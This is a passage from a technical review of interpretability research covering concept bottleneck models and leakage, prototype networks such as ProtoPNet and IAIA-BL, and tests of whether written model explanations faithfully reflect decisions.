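Much of the species information seems to come from outside the small area where a person would look for the concept. The comparison is imperfect, since changing the network may change more than the area, and very small patches can't show shapes and patterns. Adding the species loss to the 33-pixel network made the concept scores more useful for naming the bird, raising species accuracy to 55.0 per cent, but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6 per cent.

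Even small patches were often in the wrong place. In the 33-pixel network trained on species-wide labels, the strongest evidence for head concepts was near the right part 80 per cent of the time, but for body concepts only 18 per cent. The network tended to use the head, which is the best clue to the species, as evidence for wings and tails too. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had found similar signs in heatmaps. The heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the legs, though they suspected that heatmap methods might not suit these models.

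### Concept leakage

Concept scores can also carry information through their exact values. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a network that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concepts can't distinguish them. Suppose the network gives every cat 0.97 for fur and 0.93 for tail, and every dog the reverse. A person reading these scores learns only that the animal has fur and a tail. But if f subtracts the tail score from the fur score and multiplies by 100, it gets 4 for a cat and −4 for a dog, which corresponds to 98 per cent confidence in the right answer.

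Joint training favors this code because it lets the network get nearly every label right with almost no drop in concept accuracy. If both scores were 0.95 for every animal, the concept loss would be 0.1026 and the label loss would be 0.693, the same as for a coin toss. With the code, the concept loss is 0.1030 and the label loss is 0.018.

Leakage can also make a correction harmful. Suppose someone looking at a dog confirms that it has fur by changing the value for fur from 0.93 to 1. The difference is now 1 − 0.97, so the result is 3, and the model predicts "cat" with 95 per cent confidence.

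Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by training knee models with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models with one concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten, so the single score contained nearly all the information the network had about the grade. Sequential and independent models with one concept mostly had errors close to those from the true value. The researchers suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

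However, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that sequential training can leak too. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were always absent and accuracy should have been 50 per cent. It was 69 per cent, even though g had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced. A concept score reflects how close an image is to having the concept, and some digits look more like a 4 than others. The scores therefore keep some information about how the images differ, and f can learn to use it.

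Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three unrelated concepts, but only two were labelled. A network given the true values of those two had an AUC of 0.875, while a joint bottleneck reached 0.999 by encoding the third concept in the scores for the others. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not stop the leakage.

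### Yes-or-no concepts

One way to block the code in the fur-and-tail example is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it, since both animals then get the same list. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts had no connection with the answer. Ordinary scores still gave high accuracy, while yes-or-no concepts reduced it to about 50 per cent, the expected level for such data.

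Rounding also discards useful information. Havasi and colleagues trained f on true yes-or-no labels, then drew 200 lists of concepts from the predicted probabilities and averaged the resulting answers. If "fur" and "scales" each have a probability of 0.5, about a quarter of these lists contain both and a quarter contain neither, although an animal normally has one or the other. They therefore built a version that predicts the concepts in order, taking the earlier ones into account, so that drawing "fur" can make "scales" very unlikely.

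| Bird model | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Probabilities, sequential | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Probabilities, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Probabilities, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Yes-or-no concepts, predicted in order | 81.4 | 81.7 |

With λ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, the joint model almost never predicted all the concepts correctly, yet its species accuracy was 82.1 per cent. Models that predicted yes-or-no concepts in order came within a point of the best species accuracy, predicted the concepts far more accurately, and made corrections more effective. Part of the gain may come from a more powerful f, since the yes-or-no models used a two-layer network for f and the others used a linear one.

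The two figures in the last row are also suspiciously close. Each species has its own list of 112 labels, so a network could identify the species first and then output the matching list. Saralajew and colleagues make the same objection to yes-or-no concepts trained on species-wide labels. Rounding stops a network from encoding extra information in decimals, but it doesn't ensure that the network uses the wing in the image to predict the wing's colour.

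The ordered version took about 4.6 hours to train on the bird data, compared with about 53 minutes for a model using probabilities, going by the times Havasi and colleagues report. The model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) avoids predicting concepts one at a time by learning typical combinations, such as a black crown with a black throat. When a person corrects one concept, it recalculates how likely each combination is and updates the other concepts. It named 72.4 per cent of bird species correctly, compared with 67.3 per cent for a standard yes-or-no model in the same tests.

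When important concepts are missing, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of extra yes-or-no units that learn whatever else the answer requires. With only some of the named concepts available, this closed the accuracy gap between yes-or-no concepts and joint training. The extra units may have no recognisable meaning, but the model can average over them to answer from the named concepts alone. Comparing the two answers shows how much the model depends on information outside the named concepts.

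### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, took the opposite approach and gave each concept more room. Their model computes two lists of numbers for every concept, one for when it is present (c⁺) and one for when it is absent (c⁻), and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

$$\hat c=p\,c^{+}+(1-p)\,c^{-}$$

If c⁺ is (2, 0), c⁻ is (0, 1) and p is 0.1, the mixture is (0.2, 0.9). A person who sees that the concept is present can set p to 1, and f then receives (2, 0). During training, the program corrects a random quarter of the concepts this way, so f learns to respond to such corrections.

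These embeddings beat ordinary bottlenecks by up to 45 percentage points on an artificial task whose concepts left out much of the information needed for the answer. On photographs of faces with only six labelled concepts, they were 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. Corrections worked well, and a few wrong ones did little damage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest the damage was small because even the wrong list carries information about the answer.

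The same property weakens the explanation. People see only the probabilities, while f receives the full lists, which the model computes from the whole image. When Saralajew and colleagues trained embeddings on species-wide bird labels, the model identified the species correctly in 76.9 per cent of cases, but a classifier given only its displayed probabilities was correct in 69.7 per cent. With labels for individual photographs, the accuracies were 67.5 and 52.2 per cent, so the gap grew from about 7 points to 15. For ordinary bottlenecks, the corresponding gaps were about 4 points and 1 point. Blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the embedding model's displayed concept score by an average of only 0.034, yet changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases.

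*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends some leakage, because a model may need extra information to be accurate and respond well to corrections when the labelled concepts are incomplete. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage isn't always harmful, but want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Whether the bird concepts are complete depends on the labels. Havasi and colleagues treat them as complete, which is reasonable when every species has its own fixed list. Saralajew and colleagues call them incomplete, because the concepts that annotators marked in a single photograph are usually not enough to identify the bird.

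## From 2018: learning prototypes without explanation labels

A network can also do without concept labels by comparing each input with prototypes and showing the matches as pictures. But the network may match two pictures for a different reason than a person would assume, and most later research has tried to measure or fix this problem.

### Prototypes of handwritten digits

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a model built around an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. For handwritten digits, the encoder turns 784 pixels into a code of 40 numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture. The model also has 15 prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers learned in training. To classify a digit, it computes the squared distance from the digit's code to each prototype, then scores each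 class with a weighted sum of those distances. The decoder can also turn the prototypes into pictures, because they have the same form as the codes.

Training minimises

$$E+\lambda R+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{j}\min_i\|p_j-f(x_i)\|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_i\min_j\|f(x_i)-p_j\|^2$$

E is the ordinary loss for the answers, and R is the decoder's error in rebuilding the pictures. f(x) is the code of a training example, p is a prototype, and there are n examples and m prototypes. The third term pulls each prototype towards its nearest training example, so that it decodes to a realistic picture. The fourth pulls each example towards its nearest prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the data. In a test on computer-generated pictures of cars, removing the third term gave prototypes that didn't look like real images, and removing the fourth gave some that were nearly identical.

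The prototypes had almost no effect on accuracy. The model classified 99.22 per cent of the digits correctly, compared with 99.23 for an ordinary network. In the car test, where the task was to identify the viewing angle, the prototype model scored 93.5 per cent and an ordinary network 94.2, a difference of one picture in a test set of 154.

A picture of a prototype doesn't show how the model uses it. One digit prototype looked like a 2, but the model counted an image's distance from it more heavily against 7 and 8 than against 2.

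### ProtoPNet: matching parts of a photograph

The decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*. Their network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder and compares parts of images instead of whole ones. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of at least 128 numbers for each square. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species, and each prototype is a list of the same length. The similarity score for a prototype p is

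$$s=\max_{z}\;\log\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where z runs over the 49 squares and ε is a small constant. Suppose ε is 0.0001. A square at a squared distance of 0.01 from the prototype scores log(1.01/0.0101), which is 4.6. A square at a squared distance of 4 scores log(5/4.0001), or 0.22. Only the best match counts, so if these were the two closest squares, the prototype's score would be 4.6. The scores for all 49 squares also form a heatmap, which shows where the match is.

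The final layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds the results for each species. In one example, a red-bellied woodpecker matched a head prototype of its own species with a score of 6.499 and a wing prototype with a score of 4.392.

Training has three stages, which can repeat. In the first, the final layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species. The program adjusts the image network and the prototypes to minimise the ordinary label loss plus

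$$\frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_i\min_{p\in P_{y_i}}\min_z\|z-p\|^2\;-\;\frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_i\min_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\min_z\|z-p\|^2$$

Here P_y is the set of prototypes for the photograph's true species. The first term pulls at least one square of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species. The second pushes the squares away from the prototypes of other species. Suppose the smallest squared distance from any square in a grebe photograph is 0.3 to a grebe prototype and 0.5 to a prototype of another species. A later replication set λ₁ to 0.8 and λ₂ to 0.08, and with those values the two terms contribute 0.24 and −0.04.

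In the second stage, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest square from any training photograph of the same species. Each prototype then corresponds to part of a real photograph, which the network can display. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the replacement can't change a correct, confident prediction if the prototypes change little enough. They also report that this step has the same time complexity as running the images through an ordinary layer, so it shouldn't make training much slower.

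The last stage adjusts only the final layer. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a grebe because it doesn't look like an albatross".

The table compares ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds with that of the image networks it was built on.

| Image network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
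| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

Prototypes lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 points with four of the networks and raised it with the other two. On a collection of 196 car models, ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3 points of the ordinary networks'. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent on birds and 91.4 per cent on cars, but tripled the number of prototypes.

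These bird results used some location labels, because Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs with boxes that people had drawn around the birds. On full photographs, three of the networks scored between 72.7 and 75.7 per cent, about four to six points lower than on the cropped ones.

### A bird's head on its stomach

ProtoPNet uses its similarity scores to calculate its decision, so in that respect the explanation is faithful. But the scores measure similarity between lists of numbers, which may not match the similarity a person sees between pictures. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the explanation makes sense only if the network's scores agree with people's judgments about which patches are similar. They tested this in two ways.

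In one experiment, the researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. For one bird, this made a head prototype match the stomach better than it had matched the head, while the network still named the species correctly. They then tried to make any of the five best-matching prototypes match a different place in each of 200 photographs. They succeeded for 99.5 per cent of the photographs with a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18 and 93 per cent with one built on ResNet-34.

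Such noise wouldn't occur by accident, but image compression is common. In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of half the species, as might happen when a dataset combines several sources. The ResNet-18 version classified 80.2 per cent of test photographs correctly when they had the same pattern of compression, but only 44.8 per cent of the originals. Similarity scores also fell sharply on the originals, although the pictures looked almost the same. The network had learned to use the traces of compression as evidence, but its explanations still showed ordinary-looking bird parts.

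The researchers tried a fix for each problem. Training on images with adversarial noise, which is designed to mislead the network, cut the success rate of the first attack from 99.5 to 34 per cent, but it also cut accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent. Randomly compressing half of the training images made the similarity scores less erratic, and accuracy on the original photographs was 76.3 per cent, about the same as for a normal ProtoPNet. This second fix works only for misleading clues that somebody has thought of, and even then it didn't remove the problem completely.

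### What people learn from the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a classifier's answers. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, using bird species most people wouldn't know and leaving out the species names. Workers who saw one ProtoPNet prediction with its explanation believed 73.2 per cent of the correct predictions, but also 53.6 per cent of the wrong ones.

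In a harder test, workers saw explanations for four possible species and chose the species they thought was right. When ProtoPNet had classified the bird correctly, they chose correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. With heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method applied to an ordinary network, they chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right. That fell to 26.4 per cent when the network was wrong, which is when a person most needs help. Kim and colleagues didn't run this test with ProtoPNet on birds it had misclassified.

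Workers also rated how similar each pair of patches looked. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's scores, but the reported statistics imply only about ten data points per test, so this is weak evidence of a mismatch. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, a related network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

Even so, people valued explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one. Prototypes reduced accuracy on birds by at most 3.5 points, well below both figures. People may therefore accept lower accuracy to get explanations that do little to help them catch mistakes.

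*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies and proposes another human test. It objects that people are unreliable at rating vague qualities on a fine scale. It also notes that the workers saw the prototypes sorted by class and without their similarity scores, although ProtoPNet uses those scores to reach its answer. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after pilot studies because a full explanation has ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. Some of the poor results may come from the simplified display, but the full version could be too complicated for most people to use.

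### Does a prototype stay on the same part?

For *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), Huang, Xue and colleagues wanted measures that didn't depend on people's opinions, so they used the locations of 15 body parts that annotators had already marked in the bird photographs. For each prototype and test photograph, a program drew a 72-by-72-pixel box around the best match and recorded which parts were inside it.

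A prototype is consistent if its box contains the same part in at least 80 per cent of the test photographs of its species. With 30 photographs, for example, the box must contain the same part, such as the beak, in at least 24. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent. The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the box contains exactly the same parts after the program adds random noise to the photograph.

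Only 15 to 32 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, depending on which image network it used. Huang and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen examples are a poor guide to how interpretable a network is. They then changed ProtoPNet in several steps, shown here for ResNet-34.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | – | 82.3 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
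| ProtoPNet with revised training | 52.9 | 66.3 | 82.3 |
| Also scoring each species separately | 67.5 | 69.9 | 83.6 |
| Also aligning deep and shallow layers | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

Most of the improvement in consistency came from the revised training, which used a different similarity function, different settings, and a loss term that keeps a species' prototypes distinct from one another. The next change was to ProtoPNet's final layer. A chipping sparrow prototype should match the bird's wing, but the original layer leads training to discourage it from matching the almost identical wing of a field sparrow. Huang and colleagues fixed this by making each species' score depend only on its own prototypes.

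The last change addresses the loss of position in deep layers. A square in a deep layer can contain information from far outside the matching area of the photograph, so a high score for that square doesn't prove that the evidence is in that area. Shallow layers keep positions better, so an added loss term compares the similarity of each pair of squares in a deep layer with their similarity in a shallow one, and penalises large differences.

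These repairs needed no part labels for training, and accuracy rose along with consistency. But the consistency and stability scores both have limits. The box covers about a tenth of a photograph at the size ProtoPNet uses, so it can contain several parts of the head. A prototype could also stay on the head in every photograph while responding to compression artifacts there. The stability score may be too strict, because it counts a failure whenever a slight shift moves one part out of the box.

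High consistency and stability scores may not require prototype training. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) applies prototypes to ordinarily trained classifiers and reports consistency up to 9.4 points higher and stability up to 23.7 points higher than earlier prototype networks.

### Thirty marked mammograms

In medicine, a prototype in the wrong place can be dangerous, and most people would find medical images much harder to check than photographs of birds. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet to classify the edges of breast lesions. A lesion with a spiculated edge, which has spikes radiating from it, is more likely to be cancer. The network scored well in validation, but some of its prototypes for spiculated edges showed healthy tissue.

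The researchers therefore brought back explanation labels. Radiologists had drawn a box around every lesion, and one radiologist also marked the exact edge in 30 images. An added loss penalises a prototype for matching anything outside the marked edge, or outside the box if no edge was marked. It also penalises prototypes of the other edge types for matching anywhere in the image. This penalty resembles that of Ross and colleagues, but it applies to similarity scores instead of input gradients, so the program doesn't have to differentiate twice. The new network, IAIA-BL, also averages the best 5 per cent of matches instead of only the best one, because an edge extends over several squares.

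The table gives results on 78 test images. The last two rows show how much of the most strongly matching area was inside the region the radiologists marked. For the ordinary network, those rows use Grad-CAM heatmaps.

| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for edge type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Area inside the lesion box | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Area inside the marked edge | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

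The labels clearly moved the prototypes onto the lesions, although more than half of the matching area was still outside the marked edge after training. The gain in AUC over ProtoPNet is less certain, because the test set is small and the averaging may account for some or all of the gain.

IAIA-BL then predicts cancer from its three edge scores alone. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists. Training took 50 hours on one graphics processor.

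The expert work went beyond making only 30 detailed markings for roughly 440 training images. The method also used the boxes, and a radiologist had to classify every lesion's edge. If predicting cancer is the main task, those edge types are concept labels.

### Rejecting a prototype

Marking a region in one image doesn't tell the network what to ignore in the next. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, let a person reject the prototype itself. Their method, ProtoPDebug, shows each prototype with the training images that match it best. If the person rejects a match, the program cuts out the matching patch and adds it to a list of forbidden patches. Further training then includes the penalty

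$$\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\;\max_{p\in P_y,\;f\in F_y}\mathrm{act}(p,f)$$

where v is the number of classes, F is the list of forbidden patches for class y, and act is the similarity between a prototype and a patch. A second term rewards similarity to patches that the person has approved, so the network doesn't forget good prototypes. One rejection applies to every image, which is why the method needs so few.

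The researchers tested this on five bird species, after adding coloured squares to the training photographs of three of them. With one annotated example of each square, three annotations in all, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a ProtoPNet trained without the squares. The IAIA-BL penalty gave no improvement with three marked images, and still fell short with all of the roughly 200 training images marked. This was an ideal case for ProtoPDebug, because the misleading clue always looked the same and the researchers knew what it was.

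Natural backgrounds were harder. On five species chosen for their especially misleading backgrounds, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of prototype activation on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88. Correcting one mistake sometimes exposed another. After the person rejected tree branches for one species, the network learned to use a chain instead, so it needed a second round of correction.

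ProtoPDebug made a larger difference in diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays, where earlier classifiers had relied on text and other marks in the images. On X-rays from other collections, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over several rounds of correction, which is still poor for a diagnostic tool. Each training run took 5 to 30 minutes, short enough for a person to correct the network repeatedly. A later version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* adds an online experiment in which people without special training gave useful feedback. A misleading patch in an X-ray may be harder for them to recognise than a patch of sky, which anyone can reject without expertise.

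### Prototype explanations in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks still learn prototypes that are hard to understand. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives examples from PIP-Net, a more recent design, of prototypes that combine throats and heads of different colours. Its remedy, YoursProtoP, again uses help from users, this time to adjust the prototypes to the concepts they recognise. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) adds new measures to test PIP-Net, ProtoPNet and a third network, and still describes it as an unsolved problem to make a model both truly interpretable and as accurate as an ordinary one. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses a decoder, as Li and colleagues did, and adds a training term that discourages reliance on a few prototypes. It notes that producing understandable explanations consistently across datasets remains difficult.

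The displayed matches may also not be enough to determine the answer. If ProtoPNet shows three grebe matches with scores of 6, 5 and 4, and each has a weight of 1, they add 15 to the grebe's total. With ε at 0.0001, a single prototype can score up to 9.2, so two strong albatross matches could outweigh all three. A person can't rule this out without knowing the scores for the albatross and the other 198 species.

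*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) looks for explanations that do guarantee the network's prediction. Each is a set of facts about the network's internal representation that would lead to the same prediction whatever the rest of the representation contained. The researchers found that the usual prototype explanations can be misleading, and that one that guarantees the prediction can need thousands of components for a single image, even after every unnecessary component is removed.

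## From 2019: testing whether an explanation matches the decision

A ProtoPNet explanation consists of scores that the network used to reach its answer, but a written explanation has no such built-in link. The explanation loss rewards it only for resembling what people write. From 2019, researchers tested written explanations against the model's behaviour.

### What imitation rewards

The e-SNLI annotators knew the correct label and wrote explanations to justify it. Suppose the correct label for a pair of sentences is "neutral" but the network answers "contradiction". A sentence explaining why the pair is neutral would have a low explanation loss and a high BLEU score, even though it can't be the reason for the network's answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a case like this to argue against judging explanations by their similarity to human ones.

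A low explanation loss is weak evidence that the explanation matches the decision, even when the answer is right. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, point out that a large network may have enough parameters to learn both to answer and to explain well without using the same information for both.

Better explanation labels from people would not solve this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't supply the correct explanation of a model's decision, because anyone who understood the decision wouldn't need an explanation. No fixed set of labels could work for every model either, because a word that changes one model's answer may be irrelevant to another's, as Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

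Later researchers adopted Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. The pair also gave advice on testing it. They advised against asking people whether an explanation looks right, and against using the correct answers as the standard, since wrong answers need faithful explanations too. They recommended testing even models that supposedly explain themselves by design. They also warned that an explanation can help people use a model without being faithful. Their example is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlights which answers to trust, but not how the system reached them.

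Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method.

### Explanations that contradict each other

In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for cases where one model generates contradictory explanations. They tested the explain-then-predict model with attention from *e-SNLI*, in which one network generates an explanation and a second predicts the label from the explanation alone.

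The researchers first trained a reverse network that takes a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis to fit them. For each test pair, a program turned the model's explanation into contradictory versions, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into the standard wording for another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". The reverse network wrote a hypothesis for each contradictory version, and the researchers gave that hypothesis to the original model with the same premise. The attack succeeded if the model wrote one of the contradictory explanations word for word.

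One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. Given the hypothesis that he was outside in the snow, the model answered "entailment" and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." Given the hypothesis that he was outside, it answered "contradiction" and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The method found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test pairs. In a sample of 100, 82 used a realistic hypothesis, so the researchers estimate about 443 realistic cases, a success rate of 4.5 per cent. The program probably missed some contradictions because it counted only exact matches and never tried adding "not". Three searches by hand found none, which suggests that ordinary spot checks would miss the problem.

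A contradiction means that at least one explanation is unfaithful or at least one decision was faulty, but it doesn't show which. Suppose a model detects a dog when asked whether a photograph contains an animal, but misses it when asked about a husky. Its two explanations would contradict each other, yet both could be faithful. In the snowboarding example, the second network read only the explanation, so the false statement led to the wrong label. A two-stage design can therefore make the label depend on the text without making the text true or consistent. Camburu and colleagues didn't run the test on a joint model, so their result doesn't favour either design.

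### Predicting the model from its explanation

If an explanation describes a decision, it should help an observer predict that decision. But it can also help by giving away the label, which is called label leakage. Nearly all the human explanations in e-SNLI leak the label, and Hase and colleagues estimate that the same is true of about 85 per cent of those in CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions with written explanations.

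Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), uses a language model as the observer. The observer learns to predict another model's answers from the input, the explanation or both. If it can predict an answer from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. LAS measures the benefit of explanations separately for the leaking and non-leaking groups, then averages the two:

$$\mathrm{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in \text{group }k}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\big),\qquad \mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1)$$

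Each 𝟙 is 1 if the observer correctly predicts the model's answer ŷ and 0 if not. The observer sees the input x and the explanation ê for the first 𝟙, and only the input for the second. Group 1 contains the leaking explanations, group 0 contains the others, and n is the size of the group.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the observer correctly predicts 70 answers from the input alone and all 80 with the explanations, a gain of 12.5 points. For the 20 that don't give the answer away, it correctly predicts 12 answers from the input alone and 10 with the explanations, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises from 82 to 90 per cent, but LAS is only 1.25 points because it gives the two groups equal weight, despite their different sizes.

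Hase and colleagues compared four designs, all built from T5, a pretrained language model. Two were joint models, which learned to answer and explain with equal weight on the two losses. The other two were two-stage models, in which one network wrote the explanation and another read it together with the input to choose an answer. One model of each type wrote each explanation for a particular answer. The two-stage model that did this wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one.

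| Source of explanations | LAS, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | BLEU, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 | 14.73 | – |
| Joint model, no answer given | −15.83 | −7.07 | 19.54 |
| Joint model, written for its answer | 4.34 | −1.31 | 19.41 |
| Two-stage, no answer given | 0.55 | 3.76 | 19.96 |
| Two-stage, written for each answer | 6.74 | 10.32 | 20.94 |

BLEU scores were almost the same for every model, while LAS varied by more than 22 points on e-SNLI. The two-stage models had higher LAS than the matching joint models, though some differences are within the margins of error. Writing explanations for a specific answer also raised LAS, and for the joint model on e-SNLI, this made more difference than switching to two stages. When the joint model wrote without an answer, its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer. None of the four designs changed accuracy significantly.

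The researchers checked the automatic observer by playing its role themselves on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated with the observer's at 0.53, but their LAS scores for single examples correlated at only 0.29, so the observer is a rough substitute for a person. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations didn't correlate with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, which is a reason to be cautious about the many studies that rely on such ratings.

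Hase and colleagues also tried to train for this property by rewarding joint models when the observer could predict their answers and penalising them for leakage. With the more stable of two training methods, only one of four LAS scores improved significantly, from −15.83 to −10.08. A high score would still leave some doubt, because an explanation can help predict an answer without describing what produced it.

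### The same noise and the same words

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for signs that a joint model's answer and rationale depend on each other. They also used T5, which they trained to write the answer and then the rationale.

They began with two weaknesses of pipelines that choose the answer from the rationale alone. One is that the first model writes the rationale without being given an answer to support, so the text may not point to any of the possible answers. A network trained on human rationales chose the correct CoS-E answer 62.0 per cent of the time from the joint model's rationales and 53.5 per cent from the pipeline's. On e-SNLI, the figures were 90.5 and 89.1 per cent.

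The second weakness is that a good rationale may not make sense without the question. One question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". A network that reads only this sentence has to guess what the question was. Giving the network the question as well as the human rationale raised accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent on one version of CoS-E and from 68.6 to 80.8 per cent on another.

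Joint models seem to do better in these results, while two-stage models do better on LAS, but the comparisons differ. The two-stage models of Hase and colleagues also read the question. LAS discounts leakage, whereas Wiegreffe and colleagues counted anything that pointed to the correct answer.

To test the joint model itself, they added random noise to the lists of numbers that represent the input words. If the noise ruined the answers but not the explanations, or the reverse, the two could not be closely connected. On CoS-E, both held up until the noise variance reached about 15, and both collapsed by 20. At 15, the model still answered the hamburger question correctly and gave a reasonable explanation. At 20, it gave no valid answer and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger".

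The other test used gradients to find the input words that most affected the answer. The researchers hid the top 10, 20 or 30 per cent, retrained the model and measured the quality of its rationales. Hiding these words reduced that quality more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most for the rationale also reduced answer accuracy, but less than hiding the words that mattered most for the answer did.

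Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The tests are easy to pass, because two unrelated networks could also fail at the same level of noise, and both would probably need the word "hamburger". Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that the thresholds for passing were loose and some settings were poorly justified.

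### Insert a word and look for it in the explanation

Hiding words shows which ones matter on average. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested individual explanations by inserting a word or short phrase into the input. If the model's answer changes, its new explanation should mention the insertion.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit" in the hypothesis, the model answered "contradiction" and explained that "A man is not a tall person". The explanation didn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

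The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and trained an editor network to find insertions that change answers. A second test rebuilds the input from the explanation. If the stated reasons are sufficient, the model should give the same answer to the rebuilt input. One explanation for a "neutral" answer was that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. But when the premise was "People are talking" and the hypothesis was "They are having a chat", the model answered "entailment".

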